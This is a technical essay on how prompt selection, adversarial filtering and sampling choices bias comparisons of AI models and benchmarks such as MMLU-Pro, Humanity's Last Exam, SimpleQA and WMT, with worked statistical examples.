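The worst of 10,000 outputs will usually be worse than the worst of 1,000, even if the same system produced them all. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 10,000 is 3.85 below. A company with a year of logs from its old system and a week from the new one will therefore tend to find worse examples from the old system, even if the new one is no better. The same thing happens if it compares the worst 50 outputs from each, because the worst 50 average about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean in a pool of 1,000 and 2.9 below in a pool of 10,000.

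In Cao and colleagues' data, Llama-2-70B-chat's average worst score fell from 29.2 per cent with one wording per request to 15.4 per cent with four and 9.4 per cent with 11. A rival tested on four wordings could easily appear more robust than Llama tested on 11 without being so. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) runs each case ten times and calculates the lowest score among k runs for every k from 1 to 10, so readers can compare systems at the same k.

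It is best to give both systems the same prompts and the same number of runs. If that is impossible, the team can draw a random subset of the larger pool to match the smaller one. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from small pools to large ones. They estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful behaviour, then use the ten highest estimates to forecast the highest probability in a pool of up to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, which is useful for planning but far too rough to distinguish two similar systems.

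### Failures that the automatic score misses

Reviewing the outputs with the lowest automatic scores reliably finds only the kinds of failure that lower the score. Suppose systems A and B each have 100 failures in 10,000 outputs. A's failures are garbled text, which scores very low, while B's are fluent false statements, which score no lower than true ones. The 300 lowest-scoring outputs from A will include all 100 of its failures. B's failures are spread through the ranking as if at random, so its lowest 300 will include only about three. Even reviewers who judge every output perfectly will conclude that A is much worse, because they never see about 97 of B's failures.

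Teams often check an automatic grader by rereading the outputs it marked as failures, but this cannot reveal wrong answers that it accepted. Kelly and colleagues used a Gemini model to grade answers and a Claude model to audit the prompts on which models had failed. The audit found that only 3 per cent of the answers marked wrong might be acceptable, so the grader rarely rejected good answers. Because the audit covered only rejected answers, it gives no estimate of how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

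To find the hidden failures, people have to read outputs that the score rated highly. In the example, a random sample of 300 from B's other 9,700 outputs would contain about three of them.

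## How choosing one system's failures biases a comparison

Suppose a team is deciding whether to replace system A with system B. It runs B on the 500 prompts that A failed in the worked example. A second team runs A on the 500 prompts that B failed.

| Prompts reviewed | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A's 500 failures | 100% | 40% |
| B's 500 failures | 40% | 100% |
| All 10,000 prompts | 5% | 5% |

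The first team finds B far better and the second finds A far better, even though the systems are equally good. Each team judged every output correctly and gave both systems the same prompts, so these precautions don't prevent the error.

The first team's method almost guaranteed its result. The team selected only prompts on which A failed, so B could only tie or win. Even a system that failed on 90 per cent of all prompts, independently of A, would succeed on about 50 of A's 500 failures.

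The result also doesn't reflect how B does on any other prompt. If engineers fix 100 of B's 300 failures on prompts that A handles, B's true failure rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent, but B still fails on 40 per cent of A's failures. If an update instead makes B fail on another 2,000 prompts that A handles, B's true failure rate rises to 25 per cent, but the first team still measures 40 per cent.

### Running the old system again

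A's failure rate of 100 per cent applies to only one set of outputs. Suppose the team runs A, unchanged, on the same 500 prompts again, and it fails on 300. B's outputs did not affect which prompts were selected, so a new run of B should still fail on about 200. The gap in failure rates would then shrink from 60 percentage points to about 20.

The 40 points that disappeared came from chance in A's first outputs. Some prompts were on the list only because A happened to fail on them the first time, and it did not fail on them again. This is regression to the mean, and A has not improved. If A's overall failure rate is still 5 per cent, a full second run would also fail on about 200 prompts that the first run handled, but a team that reruns only the 500 will not see those failures. If the team had changed A's instructions between the two runs, even to no effect, it would probably have credited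 the change with fixing 200 failures.

The other 20 points come from weaknesses in A that B doesn't share. For example, A may often misread tables that B reads correctly. Running A more times will not close this gap, because B really is better on these prompts. But B has equally large weaknesses elsewhere, and a list of A's failures contains few of the prompts that would expose them.

### The size of the bias

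The same reasoning applies when reviewers or software give each output a score. Suppose the two systems' scores have the same average and spread, and together follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The team selects the worst share α of prompts by A's score. On those prompts, measured in standard deviations from the overall average,

- A averages −φ(z)/α
- B averages −ρφ(z)/α

where z is the cutoff below which a share α of a standard normal distribution lies, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. For the worst 5 per cent, z is −1.645 and φ(z) is 0.103, so A averages −2.06. If the correlation is 0.6, B averages 0.6 × −2.06, or −1.24. Two equal systems therefore appear to differ by 0.82 standard deviations. A could be better than B by nearly that much on average and still look worse on its own worst prompts.

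As in the table, rerunning A separates the part of this gap due to chance from the part due to weakness specific to A. If A's scores on the two runs correlate at 0.8, A averages −1.65 the second time, so each part accounts for half of the 0.82 gap. Scores from two versions of the same model probably correlate more closely than scores from two rival systems, which makes the bias smaller, but the true difference between versions is usually smaller too.

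### Noisy selection in an image test

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test image classifiers. In 2019 researchers built a second test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could, but classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Chance in the selection of photographs explained most of this drop. The researchers had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets by asking about ten people whether each photograph fitted its label, then choosing new photographs with the same acceptance rates as the old ones.

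Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed why this did not work. The new photographs came from raw search results, which were probably worse on average than the original set, because its makers had already filtered it. A high acceptance rate was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new photograph than for an original one. They compare this to having a pile of coins rigged to always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 will also land heads every time, and only more flips can distinguish it from a rigged one.

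Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected fresh judgements from 40 people per photograph. The new photographs had a slightly higher average acceptance rate than the old ones in the original data (73 against 71 per cent), but a lower one in the fresh judgements (80.7 against 85.2 per cent). After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

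The same thing can happen when a team tries to be fair by comparing outputs of A and B that received equally low ratings. If A is the better system, more of its low ratings will be due to chance, and a second round of ratings will tend to raise A's scores more than B's.

### Filtering a test with one model

*Adversarial filtering* makes a test harder by removing the questions that are easy for a chosen model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects comparisons between models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their models, BERT and its relatives, are long obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because they filtered the test with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on every filtered version.

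They used four datasets. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The filtering procedure, AFLite, works as follows:

1. Researchers train the filter model on a small part of the training data and extract its internal representation of each question.
2. They train many weak classifiers on random portions of the training questions, using only those representations.
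3. They remove every test question that more than a set share of the classifiers answers correctly.
4. They repeat the last two steps until a round removes few questions.

Stronger filters generally produced harder tests for every model. They also changed how the models ranked, even after excluding each model's results on tests it had been used to filter. The rankings were least stable on MNLI and SNLI. On the two common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order depended on the filter.

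The filter model did especially badly. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version it had filtered. Nearly every model fell, typically by several places. The weakest models couldn't rank any lower, and no model rose. Chance in the filter's first outputs can't explain much of this, because the copies being tested were trained separately from the copies used for filtering, and the results were averaged over several runs. The copies evidently shared weaknesses inherited from the same base model.

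The changes in order among the other models are harder to interpret. On the full MNLI test, the 18 models scored between 60 and 91 per cent. After filtering with the strongest model, they all scored roughly 35 to 45 per cent, where guessing would give about 33. With scores so close together, a few lucky guesses can move a model several places, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect some instability for this reason. The filters also tended to keep questions that human annotators had disagreed on.

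Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two datasets that people had written to defeat a model. For ANLI, a test like MNLI, writers saw whether the model got each new example wrong. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third of three rounds. Most models scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. A model that lacks the relevant ability should score near chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the writers had collected its particular mistakes. Results were broadly similar on AdversarialQA, a reading test made in much the same way. Only two of the 18 models had been targets in these datasets, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

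### Filtering with a panel

Makers of newer tests often let several models vote on which questions to remove. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that under such a rule a model's own vote can never raise its score, provided that the model is scored on the same answers it voted with.

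The proof compares a panel that includes the model with one in which an outside model replaces it. The replacement can change whether a question is kept only when the other votes are balanced, so that the last vote decides. In those cases, the model's vote removes the question if the model answers it correctly and keeps it otherwise. Compared with the outside model's vote, its vote can therefore only remove questions it answers correctly or keep questions it answers wrongly.

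Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels of models from stored results on BigCodeBench, a programming test. A model lost 4.07 points through its own vote on a panel of eight, and 0.39 points on a panel of 96. Li then scored the voters on answers that had played no part in the vote, from the same tasks in a different prompt format. The penalty with eight models fell to 1.24 points, roughly a third of its original size. A new format isn't the same as a rerun, so this only approximately separates chance from lasting weakness.

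Choosing items that one model fails can also lower the scores of related models. When models from one family held four of the eight seats, members of that family that had not voted lost 0.66 points relative to similar models outside it. A team that builds a hard set from its current model's failures may therefore put the next version of that model at a slight disadvantage against a competitor's model.

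The effect also appears in MMLU-Pro. Li examined separate MMLU runs of five of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro. On the questions that the filtered benchmark kept, these models scored 1.68 points lower than models of similar overall ability that weren't used in the filtering. The differences ranged from a 5.36-point loss for Llama-2-13b to a 1.06-point gain for Yi-6B. People also reviewed the questions after the model filtering, so the filter may not account for the whole effect. Penalties of this size are large enough to decide a close comparison, though they won't make a good model look terrible.

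### Differences that selection hides

Selection can also make different systems look the same. If a team reviews only the 200 prompts on which both A and B fail, each system scores zero. They would still tie after B's overall failure rate fell from 5 to 4 per cent. This is a *floor effect*, in which scores gather at the bottom of the scale and can't show differences. A *ceiling effect* occurs at the top, when nearly every system succeeds on nearly every prompt.

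On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score that guessing would give. Li looked at 31 models that had scored below 40 per cent on MMLU overall. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, they scored between 24.2 and 27.3 per cent, and guessing would give 25. In a larger group of 75 models, 261 of the 2,775 pairs changed order on those questions, compared with 16 to 39 on random sets of the same number of questions. But among the 35 models that scored at least 30 per cent on the kept questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random selection would produce. Most of the changes in order therefore occurred among models that scored close to the floor.

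A harder test can rank models in almost the same order as an easier one. *MMGist* (2026), a test of models that process images, cut a pool of 23,250 questions to 7,262 by removing those that were too easy or barely depended on the image. The average score of 27 models dropped by 20.3 points, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order). The gap between the five best and five worst models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points. These models differed widely in ability, and the filter removed uninformative questions while leaving the best models' scores well above zero.

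With current models, the ceiling is often the bigger problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because models had saturated it. In October, the company removed saturated questions from its own test of factual knowledge. Stricter scoring can sometimes separate systems without selecting different prompts, as it did when Kelly and colleagues required models to succeed every time on every variant of a prompt.

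### Two tests built from models' failures

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that several leading models had failed to answer. The paper reports that contributors made over 70,000 attempts to find such questions, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. To reach review, a question without answer options had to be one the models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question had to be one on which they did worse on average than guessing.

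When the exam appeared, GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 per cent and o1 8.0 per cent. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the non-zero scores to chance, because a model may fail a question once and get it right the next time. This is the same regression to the mean that reduced A's failures from 500 to 300. They also warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

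A model that was used to filter the exam's questions is at a disadvantage compared with a later model, so the gap between their scores somewhat overstates progress. Today's leading models came out long after the filtering, so comparisons among them should be biased only by any weaknesses they share with the old filter models. Developers and testers still use the questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its index with a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions.

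OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, used a milder filter, but one based only on OpenAI's own models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that question writers looked at four answers from these models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and went ahead with a question only if at least one answer was wrong. To check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 per cent correctly and GPT-4o 38.2 per cent, so the researchers concluded that the test was probably hard for leading models in general.

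That conclusion is reasonable, but the check can't show that the filter was fair, because GPT-4o might have led by more on unfiltered questions. If anything, its lead is more convincing because the questions were chosen to be hard for closely related models. The lead also depends on how one counts. Claude declined to answer 35 per cent of the questions and GPT-4o only 1 per cent, and of the questions each attempted, Claude got 44.5 per cent right and GPT-4o 38.0 per cent.

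*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, September 2025) corrected wrong labels, removed near-duplicates and reduced the set to 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, with 55.6 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The original filter used only OpenAI models, so GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage. Li's result for related models suggests that the disadvantage would be small, but Li studied programming tasks and panels in which only half the models came from one family.

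### A check stacked against one's own system

A team can deliberately bias a comparison against its own system. It runs its system and a rival on every prompt, scores the outputs with an automatic metric, and shows reviewers the outputs for the 5 per cent of prompts where the scores most favour the rival. If reviewers still prefer the team's system, sceptics will find the result hard to dismiss.

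To estimate the handicap, let M be the rival's lead on a prompt according to the metric, and D its lead according to human reviewers. Suppose M and D are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, and the systems are equally good, so D averages zero over all prompts. On the selected prompts, M averages 2.06 standard deviations above its mean. The rival's average lead according to human reviewers on those prompts is therefore 0.3 × 2.06, or about 0.62, standard deviations of D.

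Reviewers would prefer the rival's output on about 74 per cent of the selected prompts, even though the two systems are equally good. To tie on those prompts, the team's system would have to produce the better output on about 73 per cent of ordinary prompts. Even with only 20 selected prompts, an equally good system would win about one review in 500. A win on the selected prompts is therefore strong evidence that the team's system is better.

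A loss is weak evidence that the team's system is worse, because an equally good system would nearly always lose. A loss of only 0.3 standard deviations might even suggest that the team's system is better. But that inference requires an accurate estimate of the correlation, which few teams have. Equal systems would show a gap in the rival's favour of 0.21 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.1, and 1.03 at a correlation of 0.5.

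The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The correlation must be positive. If the metric rewards long answers and reviewers prefer short ones, the selection favours the team's own system and a win means little.
- It must be a correlation between the two leads. A metric may track human scores well because it recognises hard prompts, yet be poor at telling which of two outputs is better.
- The metric must work about equally well on all kinds of prompt. Suppose it wrongly favours the rival on long documents, which happen to be the team's speciality. The selection would then consist mostly of long documents, and a win would say nothing about short ones.

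A metric that overrates the rival by the same amount on every prompt does not bias the selection, because the same prompts still rank highest.

### Remedies for one-sided selection

The simplest fix is to keep the selected prompts but discard the outputs that led to their selection. Both systems answer again, and reviewers judge only the new outputs. In the worked example, this removes 40 of the 60 points of false advantage. If a system always gives the same output to the same prompt, only the ratings can still vary by chance, so the team needs new ratings instead. Engstrom and colleagues demonstrated this with the ImageNet-v2 data by choosing photographs using five people's judgements, then checking them against judgements they had held back. The first set overstated the true acceptance rate by 2 to 3 points.

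Fresh outputs don't remove the 20 points that come from A's own weaknesses. To remove them, the team has to pool A's failures with B's. The systems share 200 failures, so the pool contains 800 different prompts. Each system fails on 500 of them, or 62.5 per cent, so the selection no longer favours either one.

The pooled set also preserves real differences. After engineers reduce B's failure rate to 4 per cent, the pool contains 700 prompts, of which A fails on 500 and B on 400. The difference of 100 prompts equals the true difference of one percentage point across the 10,000. This works because two systems can differ only on prompts where at least one of them fails. But it requires a complete list of both systems' failures, and a real team will usually have found only some of them. The team should at least search equally hard for each system's failures, using the same prompts, automatic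 score and cutoff.

Another option is to let other systems choose the prompts. These systems should not be more closely related to one competitor than to the other, because Li found a penalty for relatives. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different filter models, which takes more computing time. Li's results support combining models, since the penalty for a model's own vote shrank as panels grew.

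Publishers of filtered tests can help by naming the models used to filter the questions and reporting those models' scores separately, as Li recommends. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compares 15 models from the five families that helped to filter it with three general-purpose models from outside those families. A gap between the two groups can signal bias from the filtering, but one group may simply be safer than the other. Li's method of replacing one model on the filtering panel with an outside model isolates the filter's effect better, though it requires every model's answer to every candidate question.

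However the prompts were selected, a team should report how often each system succeeds where the other fails. In the worked example, B succeeds on 300 of A's 500 failures, and A succeeds on 300 of B's 500. Switching to B would therefore fix 300 failures and introduce 300 others, although the first figure alone looks like a strong case for switching. The second figure takes more work to get when B is new, because the team has to run B on a broad set of prompts, find where it fails and then run A on the prompts B failed. Until then, the team can say that B fixes 60 per cent of A's known failures, but not that B is better.

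## Choosing inputs on which the systems differ or struggle

In the worked example, a random sample of 300 prompts contains, on average, only 18 on which one system succeeds and the other fails. Judging the other 282 helps to estimate how often each system fails, but not which system is better.

Chevelu, Lolive and colleagues argued in *How to Compare TTS Systems* (2015) that listening tests on random sentences can hide real improvements, because two speech synthesisers sound almost the same on many sentences. They generated more than 27,000 samples with each system, aligned the paired recordings and measured how different they were by the distance between the aligned recordings. They then ran listening tests on the most different pairs and on random ones, and reported that the most different pairs revealed significant differences between the systems.

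### Judging the likely ties last

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) used these probabilities to predict which prompts would produce ties. They measured the gap between two models' probabilities on each prompt, for example with *KL divergence*, a standard measure for comparing probability distributions, and sorted the prompts from largest gap to smallest. People judged the whole set, so the researchers could work out how many ties a team would have collected if it had stopped early.

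The largest reduction in ties came from comparing two sizes of the model Flan-T5, where the first fifth of the sorted prompts produced 54.6 per cent fewer ties than a random fifth. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22.4 per cent. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, the sorted prompts produced 1.4 per cent more ties than random ones. Boubdir and colleagues point out that models from different families tie less often to begin with, so there are fewer ties to remove. The method is therefore most promising for comparing versions of one model.

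They also found that a random order named the wrong winner in both same-family comparisons after 30 per cent of the judgements. Such an error matters less when the models are nearly tied, as the two Dolly models were. Their ratings on the full data were 1,403 and 1,397, which corresponds to an expected win rate of less than 51 per cent for the better one. The selection method is crude, because it compares how confident each model was at each point in its answer and ignores the words.

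### Maximum discrepancy competition

*Maximum discrepancy competition* compares the responses themselves. The idea comes from research on image quality, and treats a comparison as a search for counterexamples, in which the better model is the one that is harder to catch out. Feng and colleagues applied it to eight language models in five steps:

1. They built a large pool of instructions. For each of four skills (scientific knowledge, mathematical reasoning, writing and coding), they took 3,000 instructions from existing tests and developed them into 30,000 new ones.
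2. Every model answered every instruction. Software converted each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings to measure how similar two responses were.
3. For each pair of models, the procedure picked the instruction x with the lowest value of sim(y₁, y₂) + λ × sim(x, S). Here y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, S is the set of instructions already chosen, and λ sets how strongly the procedure avoids repetition. It continued until it had the top K instructions, with K set at 10.
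4. Thirteen postgraduate volunteers judged the paired responses.
5. The results went into an *Elo ranking*, a system borrowed from chess. After each comparison, a model's rating rises by η(w − e), where w is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result e is 1/(1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/τ)), where r₁ is the model's own rating and r₂ its opponent's. The constants η and τ set the scale. A win over a stronger opponent therefore earns more points than a win over a weaker one.

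Eight models make 28 pairs, so each skill required 280 judgements, regardless of the size of the pool. The first five places in the overall ranking matched those on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models. The rankings differed most on Vicuna-13B, which came eighth in this one and sixth on Chatbot Arena.

Without the repetition penalty, four of the ten writing instructions that Feng and colleagues examined were about poetry. With it, nearly every instruction was for a different kind of task.

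To compare selection rules, Feng and colleagues used each rule to rank seven models on mathematical reasoning, then checked the rankings against the models' accuracy on GSM8K, the maths test from which they had developed the instructions. Of the 21 pairs of models, their procedure ordered 20 correctly, random selection and KL divergence 18 each, and cross-entropy, the other measure Boubdir and colleagues had proposed, 16. The lead over random selection is only two pairs, which another random draw could have erased. In the abstract of the published version (2025), Feng and colleagues write that the method "reliably achieves" the reference ranking.

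The gaps between the ratings are harder to trust than the order. Feng and colleagues repeated the writing comparison with two other measures of similarity, and the ranking hardly changed. But the gap between the top and bottom models was 301 points with the original measure, 182 when GPT-4 judged similarity and 115 with BERTScore. The models were the same each time, so much of the gap depended on how the instructions were chosen.

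Choosing inputs on which the systems differ can also change what a comparison measures. The chosen writing instructions were mostly open-ended, such as requests for a short story, and the volunteers tended to prefer longer, more detailed responses. GPT-4-Turbo, which ranked first, averaged 455 words per response, while ChatGLM3-6B, which ranked last, averaged 221. The ranking might not hold for a company whose customers mostly want short emails.

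### Disputes between reward models

A *reward model* scores a language model's responses during training, to steer it towards responses that people prefer. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, used the same principle to compare ten reward models. Because reward models produce scores instead of text, the researchers could look for direct disagreement. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then looked for pairs of responses with the largest value of

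D = |(A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)|

where A₁ and A₂ are reward model A's scores for the two responses, and B₁ and B₂ are B's. If A gives the responses 0.9 and 0.2 while B gives them 0.3 and 0.8, D is 1.2.

The researchers collected responses to 1,000 prompts and picked out the ten largest disagreements for each of the 45 pairs of reward models. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better in each of the 450 cases. On a set of 200 such cases, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5 per cent of the time.

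The top reward model agreed with the judge in 91.6 per cent of its disputes with other models, and the bottom one in 24.9 per cent. When two models prefer different responses, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the agreement rates should average about 50 per cent however good the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9 per cent. The bottom model's low rate therefore does not mean that it misjudges three-quarters of ordinary responses.

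The order differed substantially from that on RewardBench 2, a fixed test of reward models, where the model that came last here had done much better. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed tests can overstate how well reward models cope with new material. Another possible reason is that extreme disagreements are unusual, and a generally sound model may do badly on them. The rescaling may also matter. If one model's scores are widely spread and another's are bunched together, the largest values of D will mostly come from cases where the first model has a strong preference. If its strong preferences are usually right, the selection favours it.

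Across five runs with different prompts and responses, the ranking varied much less than with random selection. This makes the method efficient, but a selection rule that favours one model can produce the same wrong ranking every time.

### One example from each kind of difference

*Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2024) proposed DiffUse, a method meant to cover the different ways in which two models' outputs diverge. Both models respond to every prompt, and software converts the outputs into embeddings. For each prompt, the procedure subtracts one model's embedding from the other's to get a vector that represents the direction and size of the difference. For instance, prompts on which one model adds detail that the other leaves out might have similar difference vectors. The procedure groups the vectors into clusters, one for each judgement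 the team can make, and the team judges the example nearest the centre of each cluster.

Prompts with near-identical outputs have difference vectors close to zero, so they tend to fall into one large cluster. This cluster often contains more than half of the prompts but supplies only one judgement. Prompts with large differences form many small clusters and supply most of the sample.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested DiffUse on all 666 pairs of 37 models, using six sets of summarising and question-answering tasks. They used an automatic metric instead of human judges, which they acknowledge is a limitation. The metric compared each output with a human-written reference answer. With the same number of judgements, DiffUse generally identified the better model more often than random selection did.

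A team doesn't know in advance how many judgements it needs. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore also tested a version that starts with five clusters and keeps splitting them until the winner's lead would have less than a 20 per cent probability if the models were equal, or until it has used about 200 judgements. The table gives averages over all pairs of models, with DiffUse first and random selection second.

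| Task set | Judgements used | Wrong winner | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 16 / 22 | 12.0% / 16.8% | 1.5% / 2.9% |
| XSum | 44 / 59 | 6.9% / 6.1% | 13.8% / 21.5% |
| NarrativeQA | 29 / 119 | 4.2% / 0.7% | 6.2% / 56.3% |
| QuAC | 87 / 129 | 7.8% / 4.4% | 34.0% / 59.7% |
| NaturalQuestions, with source page | 85 / 161 | 0.9% / 0.2% | 36.3% / 78.1% |
| NaturalQuestions, without source page | 189 / 192 | 0.2% / 0.1% | 93.4% / 95.5% |

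The advertised saving of up to 75 per cent matches the result for NarrativeQA. The saving was 25 to 47 per cent on four other task sets and almost nothing on the last, where the models were very close.

DiffUse also named the wrong winner more often than random selection on five of the six sets, mainly because it reached many more verdicts. On NarrativeQA, random selection gave a verdict for fewer than half of the pairs, mostly those with a wide gap. When DiffUse chose wrongly on that set, the models differed by only 6 percentage points on average, so the mistakes were fairly minor. But the stopping rule assumes random draws. A sample that exaggerates the leader's advantage will end the evaluation too soon, so the 20 per cent threshold is not a guaranteed error rate.

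Although large differences are very informative, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues got worse results when they skipped the clustering and judged only the largest ones, probably because these include oddities and repeat the same few kinds of divergence. Clustering the prompts instead of the differences in output didn't consistently beat random selection either.

### The right winner by the wrong margin

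DiffUse overestimated the winner's lead, especially in small samples. Random selection was unbiased, but its estimates more often put the wrong system ahead.

A biased sample can be better than a random one for picking the winner. Suppose systems A and B produce near-identical outputs on 8,000 of 10,000 prompts, and reviewers call these ties. On the other 2,000, reviewers prefer B on 1,200 and A on 800, so B's true lead is 400 prompts, or 4 percentage points. The team comparing them can afford 100 judgements.

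| | Random sample of all prompts | Random sample of the 2,000 differing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average result (B wins, A wins, ties) | 12, 8, 80 | 60, 40, 0 |
| Average lead for B | 4 points | 20 points |
| Chance that B comes out ahead | about 78% | about 97% |

The selected sample is much more likely to identify the better system, but it makes B's lead look five times as large as it is. A team that only has to choose between the two can use the result without adjusting it. If switching to B costs money, the team also needs to know the size of the lead. In this example, it can calculate that by multiplying the 20 points by one fifth, the share of prompts on which the outputs differ, if the systems really do tie on the other prompts.

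Outputs that the software rates as similar may not be equally good. Two dosage instructions that differ by one digit have very similar embeddings, but one of them could kill a patient. Suppose that on 500 of the 8,000 prompts with similar outputs, B gives a wrong number and A the right one. A is then better on 1,300 prompts and B on 1,200, but the selected sample still favours B by 60 to 40, and more judgements of the same kind would strengthen the wrong conclusion. A team should therefore judge at least a small random sample of the outputs that its software rates as similar.

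### Ranking many systems at once

With more than two systems, a team needs texts that separate the whole group. Zouhar and colleagues gave each text a usefulness score and selected the texts with the highest scores. Suppose n systems translate a text, and an automatic metric gives their translations the scores s₁ to sₙ, with an average of s̄. The rules were:

- Difficulty: −s̄, which favours texts with low average scores.
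- Variance: Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/n, which favours texts on which the scores are spread out.
- Consistency: the rank correlation between the systems' scores on this text and their total scores on all texts.
- Output diversity: −Σ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ)/n², summed over all pairs of translations, which favours texts that the systems translate differently.
- Item response theory: a × b, where a and b come from the statistical model described below.

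An invented example with three systems and four texts illustrates the first three rules. System A has the highest total over the four texts, and system C has the lowest.

| Text | A | B | C | Average | Variance | Order of systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | all tied |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 40 | 65 | 517 | same as overall |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 67 | reverse of overall |
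| 4 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 95 | 0.7 | same as overall |

The difficulty rule picks text 1 first, although that text can't separate the systems at all. The variance rule picks text 2. The consistency rule rates texts 2 and 4 equally highly, even though the differences on text 4 are trivial, and puts text 3 last because it contradicts the overall ranking. This makes the consistency rule risky when the metric is biased towards one system, because the rule will select the texts that best support that bias.

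*Item response theory* comes from the design of exams. It gives each system an ability θ and each text a difficulty b, a discrimination a and a maximum achievable score c. The predicted score is

c / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination measures how sharply the score rises as ability passes the difficulty of the text. If c = 1 and two systems have abilities of 0.2 and −0.2, they should score 0.69 and 0.31 on a text with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 4. If the discrimination is only 0.5, they should score 0.52 and 0.48, a difference that reviewers would struggle to see. If the discrimination is 4 but the difficulty is 2, both should score almost zero. Yet the product a × b is highest for this last text, which may be one reason the rule performed modestly.

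Zouhar and colleagues tested the rules on human scores from the 2023 round of WMT and on a set of 100 news articles summarised by 17 systems. The table shows how many texts each rule needed to rank the systems as accurately as 100 random ones. In the middle column, a model predicted each text's usefulness from the source text alone, before any system had translated it.

| Rule | Translation, outputs known | Translation, source text only | Summaries |
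|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 85 | 107 | 74 |
| Variance | 81 | 97 | 83 |
| Consistency | 71 | 90 | 71 |
| Output diversity | 77 | 79 | 89 |
| Item response theory | 87 | 92 | 100 |

Averaged over all sample sizes, choosing texts by output diversity gave the most accurate ranking of the translation systems, while choosing by difficulty was barely better than random selection. Choosing by consistency required the fewest texts. According to the paper's abstract, about 70 per cent of the test data gives the same result as all of it, but the figures in the table compare each rule with a random sample. With the best rule and a good metric, a team can therefore realistically expect to need about 30 fewer judgements for every 100 it would have made on random texts. Choosing texts with the older metrics BLEU and chrF, which count matching strings of text, was no better than choosing at random.

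Difficult texts also tend to take longer to judge. In one translation dataset, the correlation between difficulty and reviewing time was 0.33, and times ranged from less than ten seconds to more than three minutes per item. Using 15 per cent fewer texts may therefore save little or no money. Zouhar and colleagues advise against selecting by difficulty, partly for this reason and partly because it disadvantages systems whose own outputs helped to define what was difficult.

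### Difficult texts at WMT

The organisers of the 2025 contest selected difficult source texts anyway, because they wanted a harder test. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), which introduced the predictor they used, evaluates such predictors by how far human scores drop on the selected texts, not by whether the systems are ranked correctly.

The test texts were chosen for their difficulty. After all the systems had translated them, the organisers saved money by sending human annotators only the half of the material on which the translations differed most, measured by overlapping strings of characters. Because the scores cover only hard texts on which the systems disagreed, a lower average than in an earlier year would not show that translation had got worse.

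The test left the systems room to improve. Kocmi and colleagues report that for most passages at least one system produced a near-perfect translation, scoring 90 or more out of 100, but that even the best system for a language often scored below 90. Literary texts generally received the highest scores, although many people would expect them to be the hardest. From English into Estonian, for example, the best system averaged 96.8 on literature and 71.0 on speech.

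The organisers had too few literary texts to select the difficult ones, which may explain part of the gap. But speech was also hard because systems worked from automatic transcripts with errors, and annotators who mark errors may give a flat translation of a story a perfect score. So the results don't show how much difficulty the selection added.

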